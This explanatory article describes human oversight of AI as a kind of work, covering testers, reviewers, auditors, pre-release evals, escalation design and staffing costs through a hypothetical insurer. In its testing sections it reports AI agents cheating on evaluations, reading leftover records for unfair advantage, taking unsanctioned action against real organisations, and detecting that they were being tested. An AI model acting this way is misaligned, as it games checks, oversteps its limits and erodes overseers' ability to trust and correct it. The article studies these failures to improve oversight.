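# Human oversight of AI systems as a kind of work: testing, reviewing, debugging and alignment jobs

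## What oversight work is and who does it

Oversight work is paid human work done to test, check, supervise or correct an AI system. Oversight workers include contractors who grade chatbot answers, engineers who try to break a system before its release, operators who monitor driverless cars from a control room, and doctors who read AI-drafted notes before signing them. Many of them would not describe their occupation as oversight.

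Oversight work differs from other work with AI in its purpose. An engineer who builds an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions with tools, instead of only answering) may work on AI full-time without overseeing any. A claims handler who reads the agent's letters before they go out is overseeing it, even if her job title has not changed in twenty years.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition is partly a response to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight has two parts. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on what one sees, for instance by correcting an output, halting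 a process or retraining the system. An organisation must also assign people to the role and train them for it, so a colleague who happens to spot an error doesn't count. This definition works well for systems already in use. It fits less well for people who label training data or study a model before it has been given a task, and an account of oversight jobs should include them too.

Assigning a person to oversee an AI system doesn't guarantee effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions from earlier work: an effective overseer can intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in a fit state to act (not exhausted, for example) and wants to do the job properly.

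### Producing and checking

Producing an output means making a first version of it, and checking means judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. Some economists call these "execution" and "evaluation". The same person has usually done both. A lecturer, for example, marks an exam and looks over the marks before handing them in, and nobody thinks of the second step as a separate occupation. When an AI system takes over the marking, the lecturer is left with checking the marks. Faas and colleagues describe this as a shift in experts' roles from performing tasks to overseeing outputs.

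The line between producing work and checking it is not always clear. A reviewer who rewrites a bad letter from scratch is producing again. Checking also doesn't always take less work than producing, since a person may have to read the whole file to know whether a one-paragraph decision is right.

A hypothetical insurer has an AI agent that drafts 10,000 claim decisions a day, and 2% of them are faulty. Nobody knows beforehand which 200 drafts those are.

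The insurer could put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. A hospital does this if its AI system drafts radiology reports and a radiologist must sign each one before it enters the patient's record. The insurer could instead put a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In a chemical plant, for example, an automatic controller may adjust temperatures and flows while an operator watches the readings and takes over if they go wrong. At the insurer, the first arrangement would require 10,000 approvals a day. The second needs far fewer people, but they have to notice problems on their own.

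### Supervising machines before AI

People did this kind of work in chemical plants decades before they did it for AI systems. As factories automated, workers who had run machines by hand began to supervise them, and power stations and refineries came to employ control-room staff who mostly watched automatic equipment. This job turned out to be awkward, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why.

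Bainbridge argued that designers who try to remove the human operator because they consider him unreliable still leave him with work. Designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, and they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks." He monitors the automatic system and, when it fails, either takes over or calls someone who can.

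Taking over from automatic controls requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long time spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may be a novice again. Yet operators tend to be needed when something is already wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge decays too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who steps in suddenly also doesn't know the plant's current state well. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

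Bainbridge thought pure monitoring was impossible for people. Citing vigilance research going back to 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. When a computer makes decisions faster and uses more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though companies often install the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

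She suggested letting operators briefly run the process by hand in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. She was concerned that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their staff had learned as manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might therefore need the most spending on training.

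Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and cases from process plants and flight decks, where a fault may leave minutes or seconds to respond. A claims reviewer, by contrast, has a file in front of her all day, so the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display probably matters less to her than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. The argument about skill applies better to claims review. The insurer's senior handlers can judge the agent's drafts because they once decided thousands of claims themselves, and people who join after the agent arrives will not have that experience.

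### The main roles

Most of the employers are either developers, which build AI models, or deployers, which use them. The insurer is a deployer. The table sorts the work by daily tasks, and in a small firm one employee may do the work listed in several rows.

| Role | What the person does in a day | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Writes ordinary, difficult and hostile cases, runs them through a system before release and records the failures | Developer, deployer or a specialist testing firm |
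| Output reviewer | Works through a queue of drafts and approves, corrects or rejects each one | Deployer, or an outsourcing firm that works for it |
| Live supervisor | Watches alerts and activity while the system runs; pauses it or takes over when needed | Deployer |
| Debugger | Starts from a reported failure, retraces the steps behind it, changes the system and runs the case again | Developer, or the deployer's engineering team |
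| Annotator | Labels, ranks or grades examples that developers use to train or test a model | Data-labelling contractor |
| Auditor | Reads records, tests samples, interviews staff and reports on whether the controls work | Audit firm, specialist consultancy or public authority |
| Alignment researcher | Designs experiments to find out whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking, and tries out ways to make it do so | Developer, university, non-profit or government institute |

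Some of this work is very repetitive. China Daily's *AI a smart career for migrant workers* (2020) described Gong Fei, a 26-year-old former construction worker in Guizhou province, who sorted hundreds of pictures a day into two categories. His title was AI trainer, which now covers much more. China Daily's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026) lists data labelling, algorithm optimisation and system maintenance among an AI trainer's duties. Vault, a careers guide, includes verifying a model's outputs and flagging inaccurate or biased ones. The same AI trainer may therefore both prepare training data and check outputs.

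Testing can be physical. China Daily's *Thriving digital industry spurs emergence of new cutting-edge professions* (2024) reports that smart vehicle testers in China carry out tests in autonomous vehicles, check the braking and steering, and record the data.

In a small exercise on reviewing AI output, Faas and colleagues gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 82 student answers that an AI system had already graded, along with a sample solution. They had 20 minutes to find the grading errors, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this both ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about targeting certain answers, such as borderline cases or the kinds the AI seemed bad at grading. The researchers wanted ideas for better interfaces and worked with only four groups of three, so the exercise is much better evidence of how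 the work feels than of how many errors reviewers catch.

Reviewers and live supervisors deal with cases as they arrive, while debuggers look for what the cases have in common. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish "real-time" oversight, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, from "systemic" oversight, as when a system designer notices performance drifting across many patients and retrains the model. Suppose 40 of the insurer's 200 faulty drafts on some day are refusals in which the agent has misread the same policy clause. Reviewers might catch such refusals one by one every day, indefinitely, whereas a debugger who finds the misreading can prevent them.

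Gaube and colleagues add a "compliance" layer. In their example, a hospital compliance officer orders a model's retraining based on patient reports. An audit, strictly speaking, is a structured examination by someone independent of the people who run the system, so that officer isn't an auditor. An auditor at the insurer would examine how the firm finds its faulty decisions and whether anyone acts on the findings. The alignment researcher is even further from individual claims and may never see one. She studies the agent's underlying model, which many other deployers may also use.

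### Whole jobs and parts of jobs

Oversight can be a dedicated job or part of another one. An annotator at a labelling firm does it all day, while a doctor who checks an AI-written note does it for a few minutes after each consultation and is still paid and counted in statistics as a doctor. Faas and colleagues distinguish oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures, from domain experts, who know the subject well enough to judge the output.

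The second kind is hard to classify, even with a careful framework. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool flags possible bleeding on a head scan. They put the radiologist who reviews the flags in the "task layer", as a user of the tool, and reserve the "oversight layer" for people such as the senior radiologist who audits those decisions. Elsewhere in the paper, they count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as doing real-time oversight. Both classifications are reasonable, but they would produce very different totals for oversight work at the same hospital.

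Hours would be a better measure of oversight work than the number of people who do it. Counting by job title leaves out people such as doctors who check AI output as part of their work, while counting everyone who ever checks it would include a large part of the office workforce, most of whom do it for minutes a day. Official data on hours may improve a little. FedScoop (2026) reported that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to ask about AI in its American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027. The aim is to understand how the public is adopting AI, so whether the results separate checking from ordinary use will depend on the questions.

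Embedded work can also turn into dedicated work. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) imagine bookkeeping agents that reach 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, with one reviewer catching the remaining errors of fifty agents. They argue that a company with such agents would abolish the bookkeeping role and keep a small team for exceptions. The fifty-to-one ratio is their assumption, and their list of seventeen emerging occupational categories comes from a modelling exercise rather than a count of actual jobs.

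### Official occupation codes

The United States government classifies jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification. Every federal agency that publishes occupational data must use it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, so an occupation without its own code has no separate federal count. The current version dates from 2018, before companies used chatbots and agents on any scale, and someone who checks AI output for a living presumably falls under whichever older title fits best. The Federation of American Scientists says in *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* that the existing categories don't reflect emerging technology roles. Under the timetable in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the revised codes and titles are due in final form in 2027, and agencies are due to start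 using them in 2028. The first request for comments on the revision, in June 2024, singled out care workers as a possible addition, and the Bureau's summary of the request mentions no AI role.

China has gone further, adding data annotators to its national occupation list in 2020 and recognising smart vehicle testers in July 2024, according to *AI's rise sparks new professions, reshapes employment landscape* (Liu, 2024). In May 2025 the human resources ministry announced 42 new "types of work", a level below the full occupation, and Xinhua's *China recognizes 17 new professions* (2025) lists generative AI systems testing among them. The ministry's proposal, *检验检测管理工程技术人员等职业信息* (2025), places the tester under occupation 4-04-05-13, whose title translates roughly as "generative AI system application operator". Testers therefore share a code with people who use such systems to produce things,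 and a count by occupation code would mix the two.

Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026) reported in September that the latest batch of eleven includes AI agent developers, who build AI systems rather than oversee them. The additions named in these announcements do not include output reviewers, debuggers, AI auditors or alignment researchers.

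## Testing a system before release

A tester gives an AI system cases to work on, compares its output with what it should have produced, and tells whoever decides whether to release it how often and how badly it fails. Developers test the model, and deployers need to test whatever they build on it, because a model that passes its developer's tests may still misread, for example, a particular insurer's policy wording.

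*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes most of the procedure. "Evals", short for evaluations, are tests of AI systems. The guide is practitioners' advice based on the experience of Anthropic and its customers, not a controlled comparison of methods.

### Defining failure and collecting cases

The insurer's tester first has to define a faulty claim decision. Paying the wrong amount is clearly a fault, but it is harder to classify a correct refusal whose letter cites the wrong clause, or a correct payment that the agent approved without opening the repair invoice. By Anthropic's standard, two domain experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a case. If two senior claims handlers disagree about whether citing the wrong clause is a fault, the definition isn't usable yet. Software can draft a list of such questions,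 but someone who knows claims has to settle them.

The definition should also specify where to check the outcome. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which should be judged by whether the reservation exists in the database, not by a final message that the booking is complete. The insurer's tester would likewise check the payment record. She should also weigh faults by severity and agree a pass mark before the first run, since a team that has already seen a score can usually find reasons to accept it.

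Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and customer support queue. A small set is enough early on because each change to a new system tends to have a large effect. A mature agent needs more cases and harder ones.

Software can sample the insurer's thousands of closed claims, remove the names and produce variants, for instance by moving the date of a loss to the day after the policy lapsed. But handlers got some of those claims wrong, so an expert has to decide each test claim afresh and write down the correct result, which confirms that the file contains enough information to decide it. Experts also notice cases missing from the sample, such as a householder with two policies covering the same loss.

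A test set should include cases that call for a behavior and cases that don't. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, the team wrote some questions that called for a search, such as the weather, and others that didn't, such as who founded Apple. If the team had written only the first kind, a chatbot that searched for everything would have passed. Similarly, an insurance agent that refused every claim would do very well on a test set that contained only fraudulent claims.

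### Writing the grading guide

A grading guide sets out what to look for in an output and how to score it. The grader can be a piece of code, another AI model or a person. Code can check cheaply and consistently whether a payment matches the correct amount, but it may reject a valid answer in an unexpected format. A model can assess whether a refusal letter explains the decision clearly. But its grades vary between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human experts' grades.

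At the insurer, a senior handler might grade 50 letters by hand while a model grades the same 50. The tester would look at each disagreement and rewrite the guide until the two rarely disagreed. The model could then grade the rest, with the handler checking a few from time to time. Anthropic recommends scoring each quality separately and letting the grading model answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. An older page of Anthropic's documentation suggests making rules very concrete, such as marking an answer incorrect unless it names the company in its first sentence.

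The guide should usually score the result rather than the method, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody expected. In one airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. An airline might disagree, and an insurer would almost certainly object if the loophole were in its own policies. The tester should ask the people who run the business whether such a solution should pass.

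### Running the tests and counting failures

The same system can pass a case once and fail it the next time. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Testers therefore repeat each case, which software makes easy. They also start every attempt from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at records left over from earlier attempts.

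In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester who had run the test only once would probably have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack.

Repetition tells the tester how reliably the system handles a given case. To estimate how often it fails across all claims, she needs many different cases. Suppose the insurer's agent decides 300 test claims and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

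(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean tests, the tester can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean 100 faulty decisions a day if the system makes 10,000.

The table assumes that an expert spends 20 minutes establishing the right answer to each test claim.

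| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Faulty decisions a day still possible | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 hours |

A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, or 160 decisions a day. Catching a bad system takes far less work than showing that a system is good, and 300 tests are enough to expose the faults in the insurer's actual agent. Since 2% of its drafts are faulty, it would get through 300 claims without a fault only about once in 400 tries.

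The 3/*n* rule also depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real tests. Thirty claims in ten slightly different versions aren't 300 independent tests. The claims must be a random sample of those the agent will handle, so a set that the tester chose for its difficulty is a poor guide to the failure rate in daily use. A random sample will include few rare claims. If 1% of claims involve subsidence, a sample of 300 will include about three. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every fault. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

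AISI has released a tool that helps decide how many runs to pay for. It keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise, but it cannot shorten the expert's 20 minutes.

### Probing for misuse

Misuse probing, often called red-teaming, tests what a determined person could get a system to do. Failure rates matter less here, because someone who finds one approach that works can use it again. The insurer would want help from fraud investigators, who know how people inflate claims, and from security engineers, who can check whether a claimant could reach another customer's file. Software can then generate thousands of variations on their ideas. AISI has developed a method of this sort to measure how much text-based models help with three kinds of complex fraud and cybercrime.

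Developers also have outside firms test their models for dangerous abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a test using real software and hardware, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

Failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. By the same arithmetic as before, twelve failures in twelve independent attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, while one success is enough to show that the model can do the task. A model may also fail because testers set too low a limit on how much computing it could use. AISI found that raising this limit for an agent changes the abilities that testers measure.

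Testing an AI system can itself do harm, so dangerous tests now require people who can contain them as well as people who can design them. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report and later changed the security of its test systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October, US agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models.

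### Reporting and advising on release

A useful test report states the exact version of the system, its settings and safeguards, where the test cases came from, how many times each one ran, and what went wrong with the test itself. It describes serious failures individually, since an average can hide them.

Before writing up the results, the tester has to read transcripts, the full records of what the system did. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has read them. A transcript can show that the grader rejected a valid answer, or that the system passed by cheating. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Software can flag suspicious passages, but an expert may have to judge whether a shortcut was clever or illegitimate.

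The tester then advises on whether to release the system, and someone else usually decides. Besides approving or rejecting the agent outright, the insurer could release it for windscreen claims only, or hold it back to fix it and then test it again.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models shows how a test result can shape a release. A model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model had reached this level, and that it had increased testing of its safeguards. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it rated the model Critical and intended the version with fewer refusals only for a smaller group of approved security users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack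 a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### Faults in the tests themselves

For about eighteen months, developers measured their coding models with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model received a description of a fault and passed if its change to the code satisfied hidden automatic tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removing the defective ones.

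Despite that serious effort, defects remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests were too narrow, such as one that required a function name the problem description never mentioned. Others were too broad, such as a set that checked the repair of three faults when the description covered only one.

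The auditors chose problems that a model struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it means about 82 problems were flawed, which is at least 16% of the 500. The best models were scoring around 81% by then, close to the highest score an honest solver could expect.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The benchmark came from public code, which developers use to train models. All the leading models OpenAI examined, including Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce details of certain problems or their original solutions. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked others to do the same. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 problems it could validate on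 its own systems.

A tester can reduce this problem by using new or private cases. When OpenAI worried that its Astra model had been exposed to the answers to a security benchmark, it built another from 20 flaws that first became public between June and August 2026. This is easier for the insurer because its claim files were never on the internet, but it still has to keep the test claims away from the engineers who tune the agent.

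Bad tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic's staff fixed this and other defects and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. A company has more reason to look for faults that lower its own model's score than for faults that raise it, which is an argument for having outsiders check too.

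*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, sets a more demanding standard. It tests whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, would merge the model's code. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails a "blocking" criterion gets zero. Some criteria cover unstated requirements that a competent engineer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place where it occurs.

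Cognition also audited the answers. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, often because reviewers found subtle problems in the original. One automated check found a security flaw in a project's accepted code, and Cognition reported the flaw to the maintainers after a person confirmed it. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at launch, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

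The maintainers write the criteria but don't review each submission, and the score is a weighted total, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean they would merge 45.5% of the model's changes. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the previous version "Not enough info". At 40 hours a task, the hundred tasks in that version's main set would have taken 4,000 hours of labour, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

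A test designed by experts can still be set up wrongly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built to see whether models could break in without human help. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no deliberate weak route. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) writes that the institute spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

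GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But a configuration error had given the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold, as Thesis9 explains. The results are strong evidence that the two Astra models can get through a well-built network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from the outside. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

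### How live use differs

The institute's testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for testing what a model can do when its protections fail, but it cannot show how the public version behaves. The lack of defenders made the attack easier than it would be at many companies, and it meant the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra beat this network every time but solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, so a result from one set of conditions may not hold under another.

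The insurer's live conditions will differ from its test conditions in less dramatic ways that last spring's test set didn't cover. A storm can triple the number of roof claims in a week. Customers send blurred photographs and leave out dates, and some learn which descriptions get claims paid. The company also changes its policy wording.

A system may also be able to tell that it is being tested. AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was, but the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. This probably matters little for a claims agent, but it is a serious difficulty for researchers who test models for hidden aims.

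The tester can close some of the gap before release. She should test the whole product, with the same instructions, tools and permissions it will have in use, and update the test cases from recent claims. She can also run the agent in the background on each day's claims while handlers continue to decide them. An expert then reviews the cases where the agent and the handler disagree. This gives her current, untidy cases without putting any customer at risk, although it will miss mistakes that the agent and the handler both make.

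A small live release comes next. If the agent decides 1% of claims, or 100 a day, the insurer needs a month to collect 3,000 cases. Someone still has to establish whether each decision was right, because live records show only what the agent did. The insurer can add each fault it finds to a permanent set of cases that the agent should nearly always pass, and run the set again whenever it changes the agent or the developer releases a new model. Anthropic estimates that companies with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while those without them need weeks of checking.

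## Deciding when a person steps in and how many people it takes

Once the agent is live, the insurer can have people approve its decisions, watch it as it works, or check a sample of decisions afterwards. It will probably want some of all three, because some of the agent's mistakes do far more harm than others.

### Sorting the agent's actions

How an action should be handled depends mainly on its stakes, whether the company can undo it, and how easily someone can check it.

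The stakes include harm to people outside the company. Wrongly refusing a house-fire claim may leave a family without a home while saving the insurer money, at least until the family complains. The insurer can reverse the refusal quickly, but its effects are harder to undo because the family may already have borrowed money or moved away.

Ease of checking is less straightforward. If software can compare a payment with the repair invoice, a person rarely needs to. But a subsidence claim may depend on a surveyor's report and the building's history, and a reviewer with only a few minutes won't learn much from the agent's draft. The reviewer's approval gives little protection in such cases, so the insurer would do better to have a specialist decide the claim and the agent assemble the file.

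| Agent's action | Stakes | Can the insurer undo it? | Checking | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a house-fire claim | Very high | Only partly | Slow; needs the whole file | A person approves it first |
| Pay $40,000 for storm damage | High | Seldom; money is hard to recover | Moderate | A person approves it first |
| Pay $300 for a windscreen | Low | Seldom, but the loss is small | Easy; software compares the invoice | A person samples payments afterwards |
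| Ask for a missing photograph | Very low | Yes | Easy | Staff watch the daily totals |

The company can also change an action so that it needs less supervision. If the insurer holds each payment for 24 hours, staff can stop a wrong one the next morning, so checking payments afterwards works almost as well as approving them beforehand.

### The argument against approving everything

In an essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that having a person approve every action an AI system takes usually works badly. Reviewing every decision gives up much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer ends up approving decisions without really checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They say this is one extreme form of human oversight, which people often mistake for the whole of it.

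The insurer's figures support only part of this. If a handler working alone needs 20 minutes per claim, as the expert did on the test claims, 10,000 claims would take about 3,333 hours. Reviewing all of the agent's drafts at three minutes each would take 500 hours, which still saves 85% of the labour. A bigger worry is that reviewers may rubber-stamp the drafts, because they have three minutes to judge a decision that takes 20 to make, and 49 out of 50 drafts are fine.

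Competition could push companies towards more human control or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to favour good control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their example is driverless cars, where the aggressive company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But this works only if a company's errors hurt its own business. An insurer has reason to catch overpayments, but it saves money when a customer accepts a wrongful refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill such gaps.

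Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on methods that fall between having a person approve every action and having no control. Auditors can assess an AI agent before release and at intervals afterwards, and staff can monitor it for unexpected behaviour. The cybersecurity principle of "least privilege" gives the agent only the access it needs, so an insurer's AI agent might be able to read claim files but not change a customer's bank details. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically when a measure crosses a set limit, such as claim refusals doubling within an hour. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest making actions reversible and building systems that pass risky or uncertain decisions to a person.

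Engineers have used many of these methods for decades, but each works only against certain kinds of fault. A circuit breaker, for example, would stop an agent that suddenly began refusing everybody, but not one that had been getting 2% of its decisions wrong since its first day.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Programmers began supervising agents at work earlier than most people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. The three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the programmers, and nearly all 17 used agents several times a week. The paper describes four forms of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts work.

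Some developers set limits in advance. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions about the project. Others left the default settings alone. Developers also planned with the agent, agreeing on a design and breaking the task into pieces they could test separately. If the agent's plan kept missing the point, one participant personally wrote the crucial code and let the agent do the rest. Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one, and had learned from this not to go "completely hands-off".

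The form of oversight developers discussed most was reviewing the agent's work after it finished. They put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One participant read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Many also relied on shortcuts, such as looking at test results instead of the code.

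The remaining form, live monitoring, was rare. Most participants never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at its logs mostly skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because developers had already divided the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly, so it was easier to wait and look at the result.

That is the researchers' hypothesis. The interviews also suggest another reason, which is that intervening halfway often didn't work. One developer found that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The agent's account of its own reasoning was also unreliable. Some participants waited for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, instead of watching closely.

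These people were experienced, worked at well-resourced companies, and gave agents fairly small jobs in mid-2025. Waiting for the result makes much less sense when an agent works for hours or can do damage along the way. Dhanorkar and colleagues call for separate research on longer tasks.

Limits set in advance would suit the insurer because its staff write them once and they apply to all 10,000 claims a day. Planning each claim with the agent would take up most of the time the agent saves. Handlers and engineers could still plan together how the agent should treat a whole type of claim.

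### Designing escalation

Escalation means passing a case from the system to a person when the case meets a set condition. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, from error detection, in which a person notices that the system has done something wrong. Escalation arranges a handover, but if the system decides when to escalate, it will not escalate a case in which it misreads a policy clause with complete confidence.

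A developer in the Microsoft study complained of this, saying the agent was wrong about its own reasons perhaps 10% of the time and sounded very confident. The insurer should therefore base most of its conditions on facts it can check without asking the agent. It might escalate any refusal above $5,000, any claim with a missing document, and any payment where a simple calculation gives a different amount. The agent's own doubts can be another reason to escalate but shouldn't be the only one.

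The person who receives a case should see the reason it came to her, the agent's proposed decision and the documents behind it. She also needs the authority and time to change the decision.

The insurer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. It could let a small payment go ahead after two days but hold a refusal until someone has read it. Waiting can harm a customer with a hole in the roof, so each type of case needs a time limit and a second person to call.

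The insurer also has to review a random sample of the decisions that the agent did not escalate, because the escalated cases don't show what the conditions miss. If reviewers keep finding the same fault in the sample, the insurer can add a condition for it or, better, have the agent repaired.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check prevents a loss only if the output is faulty and the reviewer notices. It is therefore worth making, on average, when:

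error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the check

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer detects. Suppose it is 70% at the insurer, and that a three-minute check costs $3, which is what a reviewer costs at $60 an hour. With 2% of drafts faulty, the rule becomes:

0.02 × 0.70 × loss > $3

The loss per error must exceed about $214. If a typical fault costs less than that, checking every draft costs more than it saves.

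The average can be misleading, though, because both the error rate and the loss per error vary between types of claim. If 0.5% of windscreen decisions are faulty and each fault costs $150, a check prevents about 53 cents of loss on average, which doesn't justify its $3 cost. If 6% of house-fire decisions are faulty and each fault costs $20,000, a check prevents $840 of loss on average. The insurer could have a specialist spend several hours on each house-fire decision and still save money.

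A check made after a decision takes effect can prevent only the part of the loss that the company can still undo. If the company can undo half the loss, the break-even loss doubles to about $429.

False alarms, in which a reviewer rejects a sound draft, make checking more expensive. If reviewers reject 3% of sound drafts and each rejection costs $20 in extra work, the average check costs about $3.59 instead of $3, and the break-even loss rises from $214 to $256.

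The rule also undervalues checks in one respect, because it treats each fault as separate even though many of an agent's faults share a cause. If 40 faults a day come from one misread clause, a reviewer who reports just one of them to a debugger may prevent all of them from then on. This is a good reason to sample low-stakes decisions, even when the rule would not justify checking any one of them.

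The loss is the hardest number to obtain. The insurer knows what an overpayment costs, but has to judge how much harm a wrongful refusal does. If it counts only its own losses, the same arithmetic will tend to justify checking payments and neglecting refusals.

### Staffing the insurer

Reviewing all 10,000 drafts at three minutes each takes 500 hours a day. If each reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour day reviewing and the rest on breaks, training and meetings, the insurer would need 84 reviewers on duty.

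Alternatively, it could sample 10% of drafts at three minutes each and escalate another 5% at ten minutes each. The sample takes 50 hours a day and the escalated cases about 83. Together that is about 133 hours, which takes 23 people. At $60 an hour, the daily cost falls from $30,000 to $8,000.

These are the numbers of reviewers on duty. If the agent works seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the insurer has to employ about 118 people for full review or 33 for the selective plan, plus extra staff to cover holidays and illness.

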